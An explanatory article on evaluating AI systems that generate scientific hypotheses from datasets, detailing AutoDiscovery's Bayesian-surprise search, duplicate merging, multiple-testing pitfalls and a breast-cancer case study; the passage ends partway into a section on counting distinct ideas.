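# Automated hypothesis generation from datasets: how the output is evaluated, deduplicated and verified

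## What these systems do and what has to be checked

In automated hypothesis generation from datasets, AI systems propose scientific claims that the data might support, and usually test them on the same data. The data may be a table of survey answers, hospital records or measurements of gene activity. Most current systems run on large language models, which are programs that are trained on very large amounts of text and can write prose and code. Developers set the model up as an agent that works in steps, writing code, running it, reading the result and deciding what to do next.

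Generating hypotheses from datasets is part of a wider effort to automate research. *Autonomous scientific discovery* (Guo, Di and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that connect reading, hypothesis generation, experiments and analysis through feedback, so that new evidence shapes later decisions. A system that works only from a dataset does this without a laboratory, and its experiments are analyses of data that other people have already collected. These analyses are fast and cheap, but relying on existing data limits what they can establish.

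### From the dataset to the next hypothesis

Most of these systems follow a similar sequence. *AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) shows it clearly because it gives nearly every step to a separate agent. The system receives a dataset and a description of its columns. One agent plans an analysis, and another states a hypothesis that predicts the result. A programming agent writes the code, and an ordinary program with no language model runs it. An analyst agent reads the output and sends faulty code back, for up to six attempts. A reviewer agent then checks whether the analysis followed the plan and whether it bears on the hypothesis. If it fails either check, another agent may revise the experiment once. The system then chooses its next hypothesis, taking earlier results into account, and continues until it has used up a fixed budget.

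Mistakes can enter at any of these steps. Crashes are the least worrying because the system detects them. Code can also run without crashing but carry out the wrong analysis, which *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) lists as a major source of error. Even when the analysis is correct, the system can draw a stronger conclusion than it supports. *StatefulDiscovery* (Chen, Liu and Yang, 2026) calls this overinterpretation and gives an example using data on reading speed. The measurements directly support the claim that dyslexic readers read more slowly, but the claim that a non-native language background makes the difficulty worse requires first establishing that the groups faced comparable tasks.

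Systems differ in who picks the question. In a goal-driven system, the user supplies it. *DiscoveryBench* (2024), a set of test tasks for such systems, includes the question "How did urban land use affect the invasion of introduced plants in Catalonia?" In an open-ended system, such as AutoDiscovery, the user supplies only the data and the system chooses what to investigate. Chen and colleagues made 40 open-ended tasks by deleting the question and answer from existing goal-driven tasks. The systems in *Searching for What Matters* (2026) fall in between, since they are given a dataset and one outcome to explain, and must find several hypotheses about it.

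Each DiscoveryBench question has a single target answer, so a grader can compare the system's answer with it. An open-ended run on real data has no such answer key. It produces a list of hypotheses whose length depends largely on the budget, and nobody knows beforehand how many the list should contain.

### Context, variables and relationship

To compare hypotheses, or even to count them, one needs a definition of what a hypothesis is. *DiscoveryBench* supplies the one that later work in this area has mostly adopted. A hypothesis h is a statement of the form

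h = ψ(c, v, r): "under context c, variables v have relationship r."

The context is the set of conditions that limit the claim, such as "men over the age of 30". The variables are the things the claim connects, and the relationship is how it connects them, for example "inversely proportional". A hypothesis can also combine smaller ones. "Popularity of the product rises with age in men under 20 and falls with age in men over 40" is two claims joined by "and", and the data must support both. Whether it counts as one discovery or two depends partly on the counting convention, which is one reason to distrust raw counts.

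Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, use the example "Gene VAV1 regulates IL2 production in immune tissue". VAV1 is a gene whose protein passes on signals inside immune cells. IL2 (interleukin-2) is a protein that T cells, a type of white blood cell, release to stimulate an immune response. The context is immune tissue, the variables are VAV1 and IL2 production, and the relationship is "regulates". Small changes to the sentence have very different consequences:

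| Variant | Part that changes | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In immune tissue, the gene VAV1 controls how much IL2 cells make | Wording only | Duplicate |
| Gene VAV1 regulates IL2 production in the spleen | Context, narrowed to one immune organ | Near-duplicate |
| Gene VAV1 regulates IL2 production in lung tissue | Context, moved outside the immune system | Different claim |
| Gene ZAP70 regulates IL2 production in immune tissue | One variable | Different claim |
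| Gene VAV1 does not regulate IL2 production in immune tissue | Relationship | Opposite claim |

The spleen and lung variants differ biologically, although they look like the same kind of edit. Katzav (2015), in *Vav1*, reviews evidence that only the blood-forming system, which includes the immune cells, normally expresses the gene. A claim about the lung's own cells is therefore about cells that don't usually express VAV1. Lung tumours can be an exception, as Katzav cites a study that found the protein in 46% of 57 of them. A rule about wording therefore can't determine which changes of context are minor.

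Developers automate the comparison because there are hundreds of hypotheses. One common tool is embedding similarity. A model turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors serves as a measure of how close the texts are in meaning. This takes little compute, but it tends to pick up shared subject matter, so it may rate the last row of the table as close to the original, with which it shares its subject and almost all its words. The other common tool is a model judge, a language model that grades or compares hypotheses in place of a human. A judge can detect the word "not", but it can also make errors that are hard to see from outside. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) argues that such judgments cannot reliably establish whether a scientific result is valid.

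### Four separate questions

People call a generated hypothesis "good" or "verified" in at least four senses:

- Distinctness: does it differ from the system's other output?
- Novelty: is it new to the published literature?
- Support: does this dataset bear it out?
- Truth beyond the dataset: does it hold outside this dataset?

A hypothesis can pass on any one of these and fail on another, as the VAV1 example shows. If a system states the hypothesis once in a list of 500, it is distinct but not new. *Vav Links the T Cell Antigen Receptor to the Actin Cytoskeleton* reported in 2009 that T cells without any Vav proteins hardly multiplied, and that putting back a form of Vav1 restored both their growth and their production of cytokines, the class of signalling proteins that includes IL2. *Vav1 GEF activity is required for T cell mediated allograft rejection*, a study of mice with a mutated Vav1,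 also measured the IL2 secreted by stimulated cells. A novelty check, which compares a generated hypothesis with the published literature, should catch this one. If the system states the hypothesis ten times in different words, nine of the ten also fail on distinctness, although all ten are equally true.

By contrast, nobody had much reason to propose the lung variant, so it may well be new but is probably false. New claims are often false for this reason, so a system that searches for unpublished claims will collect a fair number that are unpublished because they are wrong.

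The difference between support and truth is easy to miss. *DiscoveryBench* defines support relative to a dataset and a verification procedure that labels a hypothesis "supported" or "unsupported". The label can change with the data or the procedure, even when the facts don't. For example, resting T cells make very little IL2, so an analysis of data from resting cells might find no link between VAV1 and IL2 and return "unsupported" for a claim that is true of stimulated cells.

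The opposite failure is the more common worry. Suppose some tissue samples contain more immune cells than others. Those samples will show more VAV1 and more IL2, so the two will be correlated, meaning they tend to vary together, whether or not one regulates the other. "Regulates" is a causal claim that changing VAV1 will change IL2 production. Huang and colleagues' system ran a test of this general kind for ZAP70, looking for correlation with IL2-related genes across tissues, and got what looks like good evidence (a p-value of 0.0088, on the scale explained below). Differences in the mixture of cells between tissues could produce that p-value by themselves.

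In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) reject the use of a large enough dataset as a general way around this. Observational data establish correlations, and inferring causes from them requires either further assumptions or an experiment. They recommend using such data to discard weak hypotheses before anyone pays for the experiment.

The experiment for VAV1 is to change the gene's activity and measure the effect on IL2. In *CRISPR activation and interference screens decode stimulation responses*, Schmidt, Steinhart and colleagues did this across the whole genome in human T cells, increasing gene activity in some cells and reducing it in others to find which genes control cytokine release. Huang and colleagues took their reference answers for IL2 from these screens. They acknowledge that these answers are approximate, but the answers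 do come from experiments that changed gene activity.

A hypothesis can pass all four tests and still be uninteresting. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (Ma, 2026) separates significance, meaning whether anyone cares about the hypothesis, from novelty and validity. Chen and colleagues similarly use a model judge to score claims separately for evidential support and for what they add to understanding, because an accurate restatement of an average can score very well on the first and badly on the second.

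### How chance produces findings

These systems very often verify a hypothesis with a statistical test. A test begins with a null hypothesis, the assumption that there is no effect (for example, that VAV1 does not regulate IL2 production). The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. By convention, many researchers treat a p-value below 0.05 as a finding. If the null hypothesis is true but the p-value is still below 0.05, the finding is a false positive, or Type I error.

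For a single planned test, a 5% risk of this is tolerable. An agent that runs tests all night is in a different position. If it tests 2,000 hypotheses and the null hypothesis is true in every case, it should expect about

2,000 × 0.05 = 100

false positives. There need be no bug anywhere in its code, and each of the 100 will arrive with a respectable p-value and probably a fluent explanation.

In that extreme case, all the findings are false. In a more ordinary case, some of the hypotheses are true, and the useful measure is the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 hypotheses describe real effects and the tests have 80% power, meaning they detect 80% of real effects. The agent then reports 80 real effects and 95 false positives (5% of the other 1,900). The false discovery rate is 95 / (95 + 80), or about 54%, even though every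 finding passed at the 0.05 level. The chance that such a finding is true depends heavily on how many of the tested hypotheses are true, so a p-value below 0.05 does not mean that a hypothesis has a 95% chance of being true.

This arithmetic assumes that the agent chose each test before seeing the data. If it finds a pattern and then tests for it in the same rows, the p-value is no longer valid. Testing on held-out data, which the developers keep from the system while it forms its hypotheses, solves this problem. It is less useful for checking whether a hypothesis is true beyond the dataset, because the held-out rows usually come from the same people, instruments and year as the rest.

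### The verification problem

The verification problem is that finding out whether a hypothesis is true costs much more than generating it. Verification here means any procedure that tests whether a hypothesis is supported, from running code on the same data to a laboratory experiment. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe the cost of generating one more hypothesis as approaching zero while physical testing stays expensive. They cite an estimate of $2.6 billion to bring a new drug to market. Scientists surveyed in *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) already reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

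The size of the mismatch depends on the field. *NOVA* (2026) puts formal mathematics at one end, where the proof-checking program Lean checks proofs mechanically and accepts no false ones. Candidate molecules come next, since laboratory tests and simulations sometimes accept a bad one or miss a good one. Hypotheses at the frontier of knowledge are at the other end, because testing them may require years of experiments or instruments that do not yet exist. Hypotheses from datasets are hard to place on this scale because the checks they need differ in difficulty. An agent needs only minutes and very little money to test whether the dataset supports a hypothesis. Checking whether the hypothesis is novel requires a literature search, and checking whether it is true beyond the dataset requires new data or an intervention.

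Ma doubts that using better models as checkers will be enough. Ma argues that a better generator lets one person produce many more plausible claims with little extra effort, while a better checker still has to work through them one at a time. The argument is mainly about research papers, and Ma cites benchmarks in which automated checkers find too few of the significant errors to serve as a filter. It is weaker where a sound mechanical check exists. Where there is no such check, it fits the complaint in *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (2026) that scientists can tell a supported answer from an invented one only by redoing the work.

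Expert time is limited, so a filter has to select which hypotheses the experts review. Its performance can be measured by precision, the share of proposed hypotheses that are right, and recall, the share of the true ones that were found. If a dataset contains 20 true hypotheses and a system proposes 50, of which 10 are right, its precision is 20% and its recall is 50%. A stricter filter usually raises precision and lowers recall. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* treats the loss of a valid result as serious, because valid results are rare in hard problems and the discarded one may have been the important one. A lenient filter avoids that loss but gives the experts more wrong hypotheses to review.

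Many developers publish little that would help an outsider with any of this. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 working systems for automated research, mostly in computing. Of these, 83% had released code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run, and only 38% reported any method of checking novelty. The novelty figure is less reliable because the people classifying the papers agreed less often about novelty checks than about released files.

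## AutoDiscovery: searching for surprising results and merging duplicates

An open-ended run has no question to answer, so the system needs a rule for choosing what to test next. AutoDiscovery favors surprise, building new hypotheses mainly on results that shifted the language model's answers. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, developed it with the University of Massachusetts Amherst. *AutoDS* (Majumder and Agarwal, 2025) introduced the first version as open-source code, and Ai2 has offered a hosted version under the name AutoDiscovery since February 2026.

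Earlier open-ended systems mostly rewarded variety, or asked a model how interesting each hypothesis was. Agarwal and colleagues argue that there are too many possible hypotheses for variety alone to guide a search, and that scientists disagree too much about what is interesting for an automated rating to be reliable. They chose surprise partly because Shi and Evans reported in 2023 that improbable combinations of ideas are often associated with high scientific impact. That finding is fairly weak support for using surprise to guide an automated search. Shi and Evans studied published research, which had already passed some kind of review, whereas an agent's analysis may be surprising because it is wrong.

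### From yes-or-no answers to a measure of surprise

AutoDiscovery measures a language model's "belief" in a hypothesis by counting its answers to a repeated question. Before the analysis runs, the system prompts the model n times to judge whether the hypothesis is true, giving it only the hypothesis. The answers can differ because the model's output is sampled with some randomness. After the analysis, the system adds the results to the prompt and repeats the question n times. Agarwal and colleagues used n = 30 with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and n = 8 with o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering.

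The system turns these counts into two Beta distributions. A Beta distribution spreads probability over the numbers from 0 to 1, so it can describe uncertainty about a probability (here, the probability that the data support the hypothesis). Beta(a, b) has a mean of a / (a + b) and becomes narrower as a and b grow. The system starts from the flat distribution Beta(1, 1), adds one to a for each yes and adds one to b for each no. With k₁ yes answers before the result and k₂ after it, this gives:

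before: Beta(1 + k₁, 1 + n − k₁)

after: Beta(1 + k₁ + k₂, 1 + (n − k₁) + (n − k₂))

Suppose the dataset for the VAV1 hypothesis comes from resting T cells. The model answers yes 24 times out of 30 before the analysis. The analysis finds no link with IL2, and the model then answers yes only 3 times out of 30. The distribution is Beta(25, 7) before the analysis, with a mean of 25/32, or 0.78, and Beta(28, 34) after it, with a mean of 28/62, or 0.45. The second distribution includes the first 30 answers, so its mean stays above 0.10, the share of yes answers in the second round.

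Bayesian surprise is the distance between the two distributions, which the system measures with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

surprise = ∫ p_after(θ) ln [p_after(θ) / p_before(θ)] dθ

Here θ is the probability that the data support the hypothesis. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as the second puts more weight where the first had little. In the example it is about 7.6 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

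To count as a surprise, a result needs both a large divergence and a mean that reaches or crosses 0.5, so that the model no longer favors its original answer. In the example, the mean falls from 0.78 to 0.45, so the result counts. For a hypothesis that starts above 0.5, the rule reduces to k₁ + k₂ ≤ n. With n = 30, if 24 of the first answers are yes, at most 6 of the later ones can be, and if all 30 are yes, every later answer must be no.

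This test for surprise is weak near the middle of the scale. If the model answers yes 16 times before seeing the result and 14 times after, the mean moves from 0.53 to exactly 0.50, which counts as a surprise even though random variation between the two rounds of sampling could easily produce that shift. The original search reward was 1 for a surprise and 0 for anything else, so such a result received the same reward as the VAV1 result above.

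When Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-4o for its updated belief instead of calculating it with the formulas, they found that its new answers did not reflect its earlier ones. For the hypothesis "Health is a strong predictor of lifespan", the mean belief was 0.96 before they gave the model 25 supporting and 25 contradicting statements. The new answers alone gave a belief of 0.51. Combining them with the earlier answers gave 0.74, which seems more reasonable for evenly balanced evidence.

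In February 2026 the team revised the method and published a changelog. Yes-or-no answers had exaggerated the model's beliefs, because a model that leans moderately towards a hypothesis may answer yes nearly every time. The model now either declines to comment or chooses one of five answers from "definitely false" to "definitely true", which score 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Users can change how much weight the new evidence gets relative to the old belief. The search also now uses the change in the mean instead of the KL divergence, and a reward that grows with the size of that change instead of an all-or-nothing reward. This should remove much of the problem near 0.5.

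### How the search chooses what to test

The system arranges its hypotheses in a tree. To add one, it picks an existing hypothesis as the parent and gives the generating agent every experiment and result on the path from the root to that parent, so later tests in a branch can build on earlier ones. It picks the parent using Monte Carlo tree search, a method long used in game-playing programs. The search has to divide a fixed budget between branches that have produced surprises and branches it has hardly tried.

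It does this by giving each hypothesis H a score called UCT (upper confidence bound applied to trees):

UCT(H) = S(H) / N(H) + C × √(2 ln N(parent) / N(H))

S(H) is the number of surprises found at H and below it, and N(H) is the number of times the search has visited that part of the tree. The first term is therefore the branch's average number of surprises per visit. The second term is large for branches with few visits, and the constant C sets the weight of this term.

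Suppose the search has visited a parent 100 times. Branch A has produced 16 surprises in 40 visits, and branch B has produced 1 in 5. With C = 1, A scores 0.40 + 0.48 = 0.88 and B scores 0.20 + 1.36 = 1.56, so the search chooses B even though its average is lower. With C = 0.2, the scores are about 0.50 and 0.47, so the search chooses A. With C = 0, the search always follows the best average so far, which is the "greedy" search the team used as one of its comparisons.

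A language model can propose an almost unlimited number of children for any hypothesis, so the search also needs a rule for when to add another. The published method uses progressive widening, which allows a new child only while the parent has fewer than k × N^α children, where N is the parent's number of visits and k and α are settings. With k = 1 and α = 0.5, a parent with 25 visits can have up to 5 children and one with 100 visits up to 10. Once a parent reaches its limit, the search moves down to the child with the highest UCT score and applies the rule again there. After each test, it updates the counts back to the root.

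The team later dropped progressive widening because it produced wide, shallow trees with rather simple hypotheses. At each step, the revised search compares a hypothesis with its children. It moves to a child if one scores higher, and otherwise expands the current hypothesis. The search starts from eight separate hypotheses so that one lucky early result doesn't dominate. It can also run several tests at once. On melanoma and breast cancer data, running 500 tests in batches of five took roughly eight hours, about as long as running 100 tests one at a time.

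### Merging duplicates

The generating agent's instructions forbid it to repeat an experiment plan, but it sees only its own branch and can repeat something from another. AutoDiscovery looks for these duplicates with a clustering procedure:

1. A model converts each hypothesis into an embedding.
2. A standard algorithm, hierarchical agglomerative clustering, starts with every hypothesis in its own cluster and repeatedly joins the two closest. The record of these joins is a tree of proposed merges.
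3. For each proposed merge, the system takes one representative hypothesis from each cluster, splits it into context, variables and relationship, and repeatedly asks GPT-4o whether the two are equivalent.
4. If more than 70% of the answers are yes, the clusters merge. Otherwise they stay apart.

Combining embeddings with a language model makes sense because a merge tree of 500 hypotheses has only 499 joins, while comparing every pair would take 124,750 comparisons. The language model can also reject a pair that embeddings alone might confuse, such as the VAV1 hypothesis and its negation.

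But the embeddings still determine which pairs the model compares, so duplicates can be missed. Suppose the VAV1 hypothesis is closer to the ZAP70 version, which has nearly the same wording, than to its own paraphrase. The ZAP70 merge comes first in the tree, and the model correctly rejects it. The next merge would add the paraphrase to that pair, but the procedure doesn't consider merges above a rejected one, so the paraphrase stays in the list as a separate discovery.

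The instructions to the model also require duplicates to have identical contexts, so the claim about VAV1 in the spleen should stay separate from the claim about immune tissue in general. This is defensible, but it means a count of "unique" hypotheses can include many near-duplicates.

The system merges duplicates once, after it has used its whole budget. This shortens the list a scientist has to read but doesn't reduce the number of tests. Merging also happens too late to correct the search, which may already have been rewarded twice for the same finding.

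### What the experiments measured

Agarwal and colleagues ran AutoDiscovery on 21 datasets from biology, economics, finance and behavioural science, with a budget of 500 hypotheses for each. Five datasets came from DiscoveryBench, 15 came from BLADE, another set of data-analysis tasks, and one was SEA-AD, which contains data on donated brains at different stages of Alzheimer's disease. The rival methods used the same agents and the same model, GPT-4o, and differed only in how they searched. One generated every hypothesis independently, one followed a single line of hypotheses, and two used other kinds of tree search (greedy search and beam search, which keeps the best eight candidates at each level).

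AutoDiscovery found 5–29% more surprising hypotheses than competing methods and came first on 17 of the 21 datasets. This is good evidence that the search works as intended, but not much evidence about the quality of the discoveries, because the same language model that steered the search also determined which results counted as surprising.

AutoDiscovery's advantage probably comes partly from proposing fewer duplicates. When the team counted all unique hypotheses, surprising or not, the methods followed much the same trend. With o4-mini in place of GPT-4o, greedy search did as well as AutoDiscovery, and the team suspects this is because o4-mini proposes fewer duplicates anyway. They expect greedy search to fall behind with a larger budget, but they didn't test that. For a current model, the choice of search method may matter less than the headline figure suggests.

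They also tried a conventional program that enumerates up to a million contexts and runs simple statistics in each, with no language model in the search. It finished in under ten minutes, whereas AutoDiscovery, at its average of 75 seconds per hypothesis, would take more than ten hours to run 500 tests in sequence. Many of the program's results were the same relationship in slightly different subgroups, but an average of 109 surprising hypotheses per dataset remained after merging. The team describes these as shallow and suggests using such a program for a first pass.

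To find out whether people were surprised too, the team compared four versions of the search on four datasets. One used Bayesian surprise as the reward. The others asked the model directly whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful. Three people with a master's degree or doctorate in a scientific or technical subject rated each hypothesis. The average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

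| Reward that guided the search | Surprising | Interesting | Useful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bayesian surprise | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Model's direct rating of surprise | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Model's rating of interest | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Model's rating of usefulness | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

The difference in the first column is very large, which suggests that asking a model whether something is surprising is a poor substitute for measuring how its answers change. The other columns barely differ. The team concludes that "interesting" and "useful" are too vague to guide a search, but these people may also have found surprising hypotheses no more interesting or useful than the rest.

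The first column also needs careful reading, because the survey asked people how strongly they believed each hypothesis but didn't show them the result and ask again. Their "surprise" therefore seems to come from comparing their belief with the system's own verdict. If the system wrongly rejected a true hypothesis, a rater who had correctly believed it would count as surprised. The paper describes the raters as domain experts, but the recruitment criteria required only a broadly technical degree, and the median rater spent 20 minutes on 20 hypotheses.

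Two of the published numbers are puzzling. The study covered 1,620 hypotheses according to the results section, but "500+" according to the introduction. Three ratings each for 540 hypotheses would make 1,620, so the larger number may be a count of ratings. The overall score of 0.67 is also higher than the score in every subgroup of raters (0.64, 0.66 and 0.62 for low, medium and high familiarity with the subject). An ordinary average of the subgroup scores can't be higher than all of them, so the team must have combined the ratings in some other way. Neither discrepancy undermines the gap between 0.67 and 0.21.

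AutoDiscovery also reports its authors' own check of 175 experiments, all from one run on a dataset about body weight and income. They judged 98.6% of the agents' plans valid, meaning that the data allowed the plan and that it helped to test the hypothesis. They judged 98.0% of the implementations faithful to the plan. Code can follow a valid plan faithfully and still reach a false conclusion, for instance because the sample is small or a confounding variable is missing.

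They also checked 120 pairs of hypotheses that the system had merged, from five datasets, and judged 90.8% to be real duplicates. All the pairs came from inside clusters, so this measures the precision of the merging. Its recall is unknown because nobody counted the duplicates left in separate clusters. The annotators also had an easier standard than the model. They were asked whether two hypotheses were "exact or near-duplicates in meaning", while the model was told to require identical contexts. Even by that easier standard, about one merge in eleven was wrong, and each wrong merge can remove a distinct hypothesis from the list.

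### Why surprising results are more often wrong

Coding errors and chance can both produce surprising results. Both should be more common among the surprises than in the run as a whole, because a mistaken result is more likely than a correct one to contradict a correct belief. If 2% of implementations are unfaithful, as in the check above, a run of 500 contains about 10 of them. If 100 results in that run are surprising and include all 10 unfaithful ones, then 10% of the surprises come from unfaithful implementations.

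Chance can do more damage. Suppose a model has good judgement and is right about 90% of 500 hypotheses before any test. It expects 300 to be true, of which 270 are, and expects 200 to be false, of which 180 are. Suppose also that each test has a 5% risk of a false positive and 80% power, and that the model's belief always follows the test. The results would then be:

| Model's expectation | Test result | Number | Of these, wrong |
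| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True | Supported | 217.5 | 1.5 |
| True | Unsupported (a surprise) | 82.5 | 54 |
| False | Supported (a surprise) | 25 | 9 |
| False | Unsupported | 175 | 4 |

Of the 107.5 surprises, 63 (59%) are wrong, compared with 5.5 of the 392.5 expected results (1.4%). These numbers are invented, and a real model's beliefs wouldn't always change to match a single test, but surprises are generally less reliable than expected results when the model's initial beliefs are better than guesses. If they were no better than guesses, surprises would be as reliable as other results. The better the initial beliefs are, the larger the share of surprises that come from bad tests.

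Most of the wrong results in this example are real effects that the test missed. This matters because Agarwal and colleagues found that AutoDiscovery's surprises more often moved from "supported" to "unsupported" than the other way. One of their sample outputs, from the Alzheimer's data, shows how inconclusive an "unsupported" result can be. An agent tested whether education changes the relationship between brain pathology and the score on a 30-point cognitive test. With 80 donors, it got a p-value of 0.98, but the confidence interval ran from −0.34 to 0.33 points per year of education per stage of disease. Over five years of education and three stages, that allows a difference of about 5 points in either direction.

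Neither the original method nor the February 2026 changelog includes a correction for running hundreds of tests. An agent may adjust the p-values within its own analysis, but the system doesn't adjust them across the run. Existing methods for doing this would reduce chance findings but would also cause the system to miss more real effects.

Surprise is also a weak measure of novelty. The published version of AutoDiscovery doesn't search the literature, so a well-known result can score highly if the model fails to recall it, and a new result scores zero if the model predicts it correctly. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that surprise to the model is only a proxy for novelty to humans, and they suggest including citations in the calculation.

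AutoDiscovery can count the same underlying fact as a surprise more than once, because it collects the model's first round of answers without showing it what earlier tests found. For example, if a test on a dataset of resting cells finds no link between VAV1 and IL2, the same result for ZAP70 should be easy to predict, since resting cells make very little IL2 whichever gene is tested. AutoDiscovery would still count it as a second surprise, and the clustering would rightly keep the two hypotheses apart because they name different genes. *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (2026) addresses this by updating the model's starting beliefs with evidence from earlier tests. With this change, 37% of the surprises from the original search were no longer surprising.

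### What users have found and checked

By the end of May 2026, users of the hosted version had generated more than 46,000 hypotheses, according to Ai2's *Introducing AutoDiscovery* (2026). A run can contain up to 500, and the user can open each one to see the analysis and code. SiliconANGLE's *Ai2 introduces AutoDiscovery, an automated scientific discovery AI system* (2026) quotes Fabio Favoretto, a marine ecologist at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, who calls the ability to generate many hypotheses for users to evaluate "extremely powerful". Ai2 reports that some of the system's social-science findings appeared in a peer-reviewed paper after independent verification. A talk notice, alphaXiv's *Data-driven Discovery at Ai2* (2026), also mentions verified discoveries in oncology and ecology. These reports don't include the number of findings that users checked and rejected, so they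 can't be used to calculate a success rate.

Ai2's main example concerns two genes that are often mutated in breast cancer. AutoDiscovery found that tumours with a PIK3CA mutation had fewer TP53 mutations than chance would predict, and its mean belief rose from 0.50 to 0.82. Under the original formula, a belief of 0.50 could not rise above 0.75, so the larger increase evidently depends on the newer settings. Ai2 suggests that the two mutations may have the same effect or that cells with both may die. But PIK3CA mutations are most common in hormone-sensitive tumours and TP53 mutations in a more aggressive type, so a dataset that mixes the types would show this pattern even if the mutations had no effect on each other.

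In *Surprisal-based large language models reveal immunologic insights in lobular breast cancer*, Majumder, Linak and colleagues applied AutoDiscovery to records of 1,097 patients in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection that researchers have studied for years. The first run, which had no expert guidance, tested 100 hypotheses at about $0.19 each. Of these, 89 were unique and 27 were "positive", meaning that the result had made the hypothesis more believable. None was clinically useful. One of the 27 was a reworded duplicate that the automatic merging had missed, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often this happens.

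A breast cancer specialist then spent about four hours writing short comments on the other 26. A second run, given these comments, tested 500 hypotheses and produced 15 duplicates, 20 technical failures and 108 positive results, many of which restated known biology. The team focused on the 13 whose mean belief had risen by more than 0.2 and chose the third-ranked one. According to this hypothesis, lobular tumours, which make up roughly 15% of US breast cancers, have higher activity of two immune genes, PDCD1 and CD274, than the more common ductal tumours. Existing immunotherapy drugs target the proteins these genes encode. Doctors have generally regarded lobular tumours as unresponsive to such treatment, and several trials have excluded them.

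The specialist worked in immunotherapy, so their comments may well have pointed the second run towards immune genes. The idea was also not entirely new. Majumder and colleagues cite earlier studies of the same collection that had suggested a stronger immune response in lobular tumours, and a small trial in which two of three lobular patients and one of 13 ductal patients responded to an immunotherapy drug. They say their contribution was to extend the pattern across subtypes and check it in tissue.

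Ai2 (2026), announcing a partnership with the Providence Swedish Cancer Institute, describes the finding as validated in an independent dataset and confirmed in the laboratory. The dataset was METABRIC, a European collection with 74 lobular and 696 ductal tumours in the hormone-sensitive, HER2-negative subtype. Both genes were more active in the lobular group, with p-values of 0.034 and 0.032, but the medians were very close (5.54 against 5.48 for PDCD1, and 5.51 against 5.45 for CD274). This supports the direction of the claim in one subtype, but it doesn't test the others or show whether so small a difference matters to patients.

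The laboratory work found more T cells carrying the PDCD1 protein in 12 lobular tumours than in normal breast tissue. This result is useful to anyone considering immunotherapy for patients with lobular tumours. But the comparison included no ductal tumours, so it can't confirm the hypothesis that lobular tumours have more of these cells than ductal ones.

The 500 hypotheses in the second run cost about $0.20 each, or around $100 in total. Experts spent roughly 10 minutes reviewing each hypothesis in the first run, so reviewing the 108 positive results at that rate would take 18 hours. Majumder and colleagues report outside data and tissue work for only one of these results. They lacked the resources to validate every surprising hypothesis and expect some of the others to be wrong.

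## Counting how many generated hypotheses are different

AutoDiscovery's merging step uses a language model to judge whether two hypotheses are equivalent. Association-rule mining, an older data-mining method developed in the 1990s, searches records such as shopping baskets for items that people tend to buy together. It produces far more patterns than anyone can read, but a program can determine exactly which are redundant without that kind of judgment.

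### An exact test for redundancy

Suppose a shop has four customers. All four buy bread, three of them also buy butter, and two of those three also buy jam. Three items can form seven combinations, but these occur in only three different groups of baskets:

| Baskets | Combinations found in exactly these baskets | Closed itemset |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All four | Bread | Bread |
| The three with butter | Butter; bread and butter | Bread and butter |
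| The two with jam | Jam; bread and jam; butter and jam; all three | Bread, butter and jam |

A combination is a closed itemset if every larger combination that includes it appears in fewer baskets. The program can keep the three closed itemsets and drop the other four combinations without losing information, because each dropped combination has the same count as the smallest closed itemset that contains it. Similarly, if the program has a rule that everyone who buys jam also buys bread and butter, it doesn't need to list "people who buy jam buy butter" as a separate discovery.

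This test compares rows of data and does not account for meaning, so its result is exact but holds only for the dataset tested. For example, adding a fifth customer who bought only jam would make jam a closed itemset too.

There is no exact test for whether two sentences in ordinary language make the same claim, so developers use a similarity threshold, a model judge or a rule that compares the parts of each hypothesis.

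A similarity threshold treats two hypotheses as duplicates if the cosine between their embeddings is above a set value, such as 0.8. It may merge claims that differ by only a word or two, such as the VAV1 hypothesis and its negation, or a claim about men and the same claim about women. It may also miss a paraphrase that uses different vocabulary. Hypothesis B can also count as a duplicate of both A and C when A and C are not duplicates of each other. If A and B have a similarity of 0.85, and so do B and C, the similarity of A and C can be as low as 0.45. The threshold alone then doesn't determine whether to count one hypothesis or two.

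A model judge can give different answers to the same question. *ShadowMiner v1* (Choi, 2026) describes a system that generates hypotheses from AI papers and uses OpenAI's o3 to decide whether later papers match them. Because o3's answers sometimes varied, Choi asked each question three times and took the majority answer. Of the 40 hypotheses that matched a paper, 7 did so by two votes to one.

To merge different names for the same concept or research problem, Choi first selects pairs with similar spelling. Choi then merges the pairs that are nearly identical or have very close embeddings, and sends only the rest of these pairs to a language model. This greatly reduces the number of model calls, but "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" would probably never reach the model because their spellings are so different.

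A structured rule compares the context, variables and relationship of two hypotheses separately, so it can distinguish claims about different populations. It needs standard names for all three, and it must specify whether the order of the variables matters for each relationship. "Income is correlated with education" and "education is correlated with income" are the same claim, but "income raises education" and "education raises income" are not. OpenHypBench, the subject of the next section, uses a rule based on mechanisms to decide whether two hypotheses are the same.

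### An early count: 200 of 4,000 ideas

Si and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, gave an early indication of how much language models repeat themselves. They asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 4,000 short research ideas on each of seven topics in language-model research, such as factuality and bias. Each prompt contained the titles and abstracts of ten papers rather than a dataset, along with the titles of all earlier ideas and an instruction not to repeat them.

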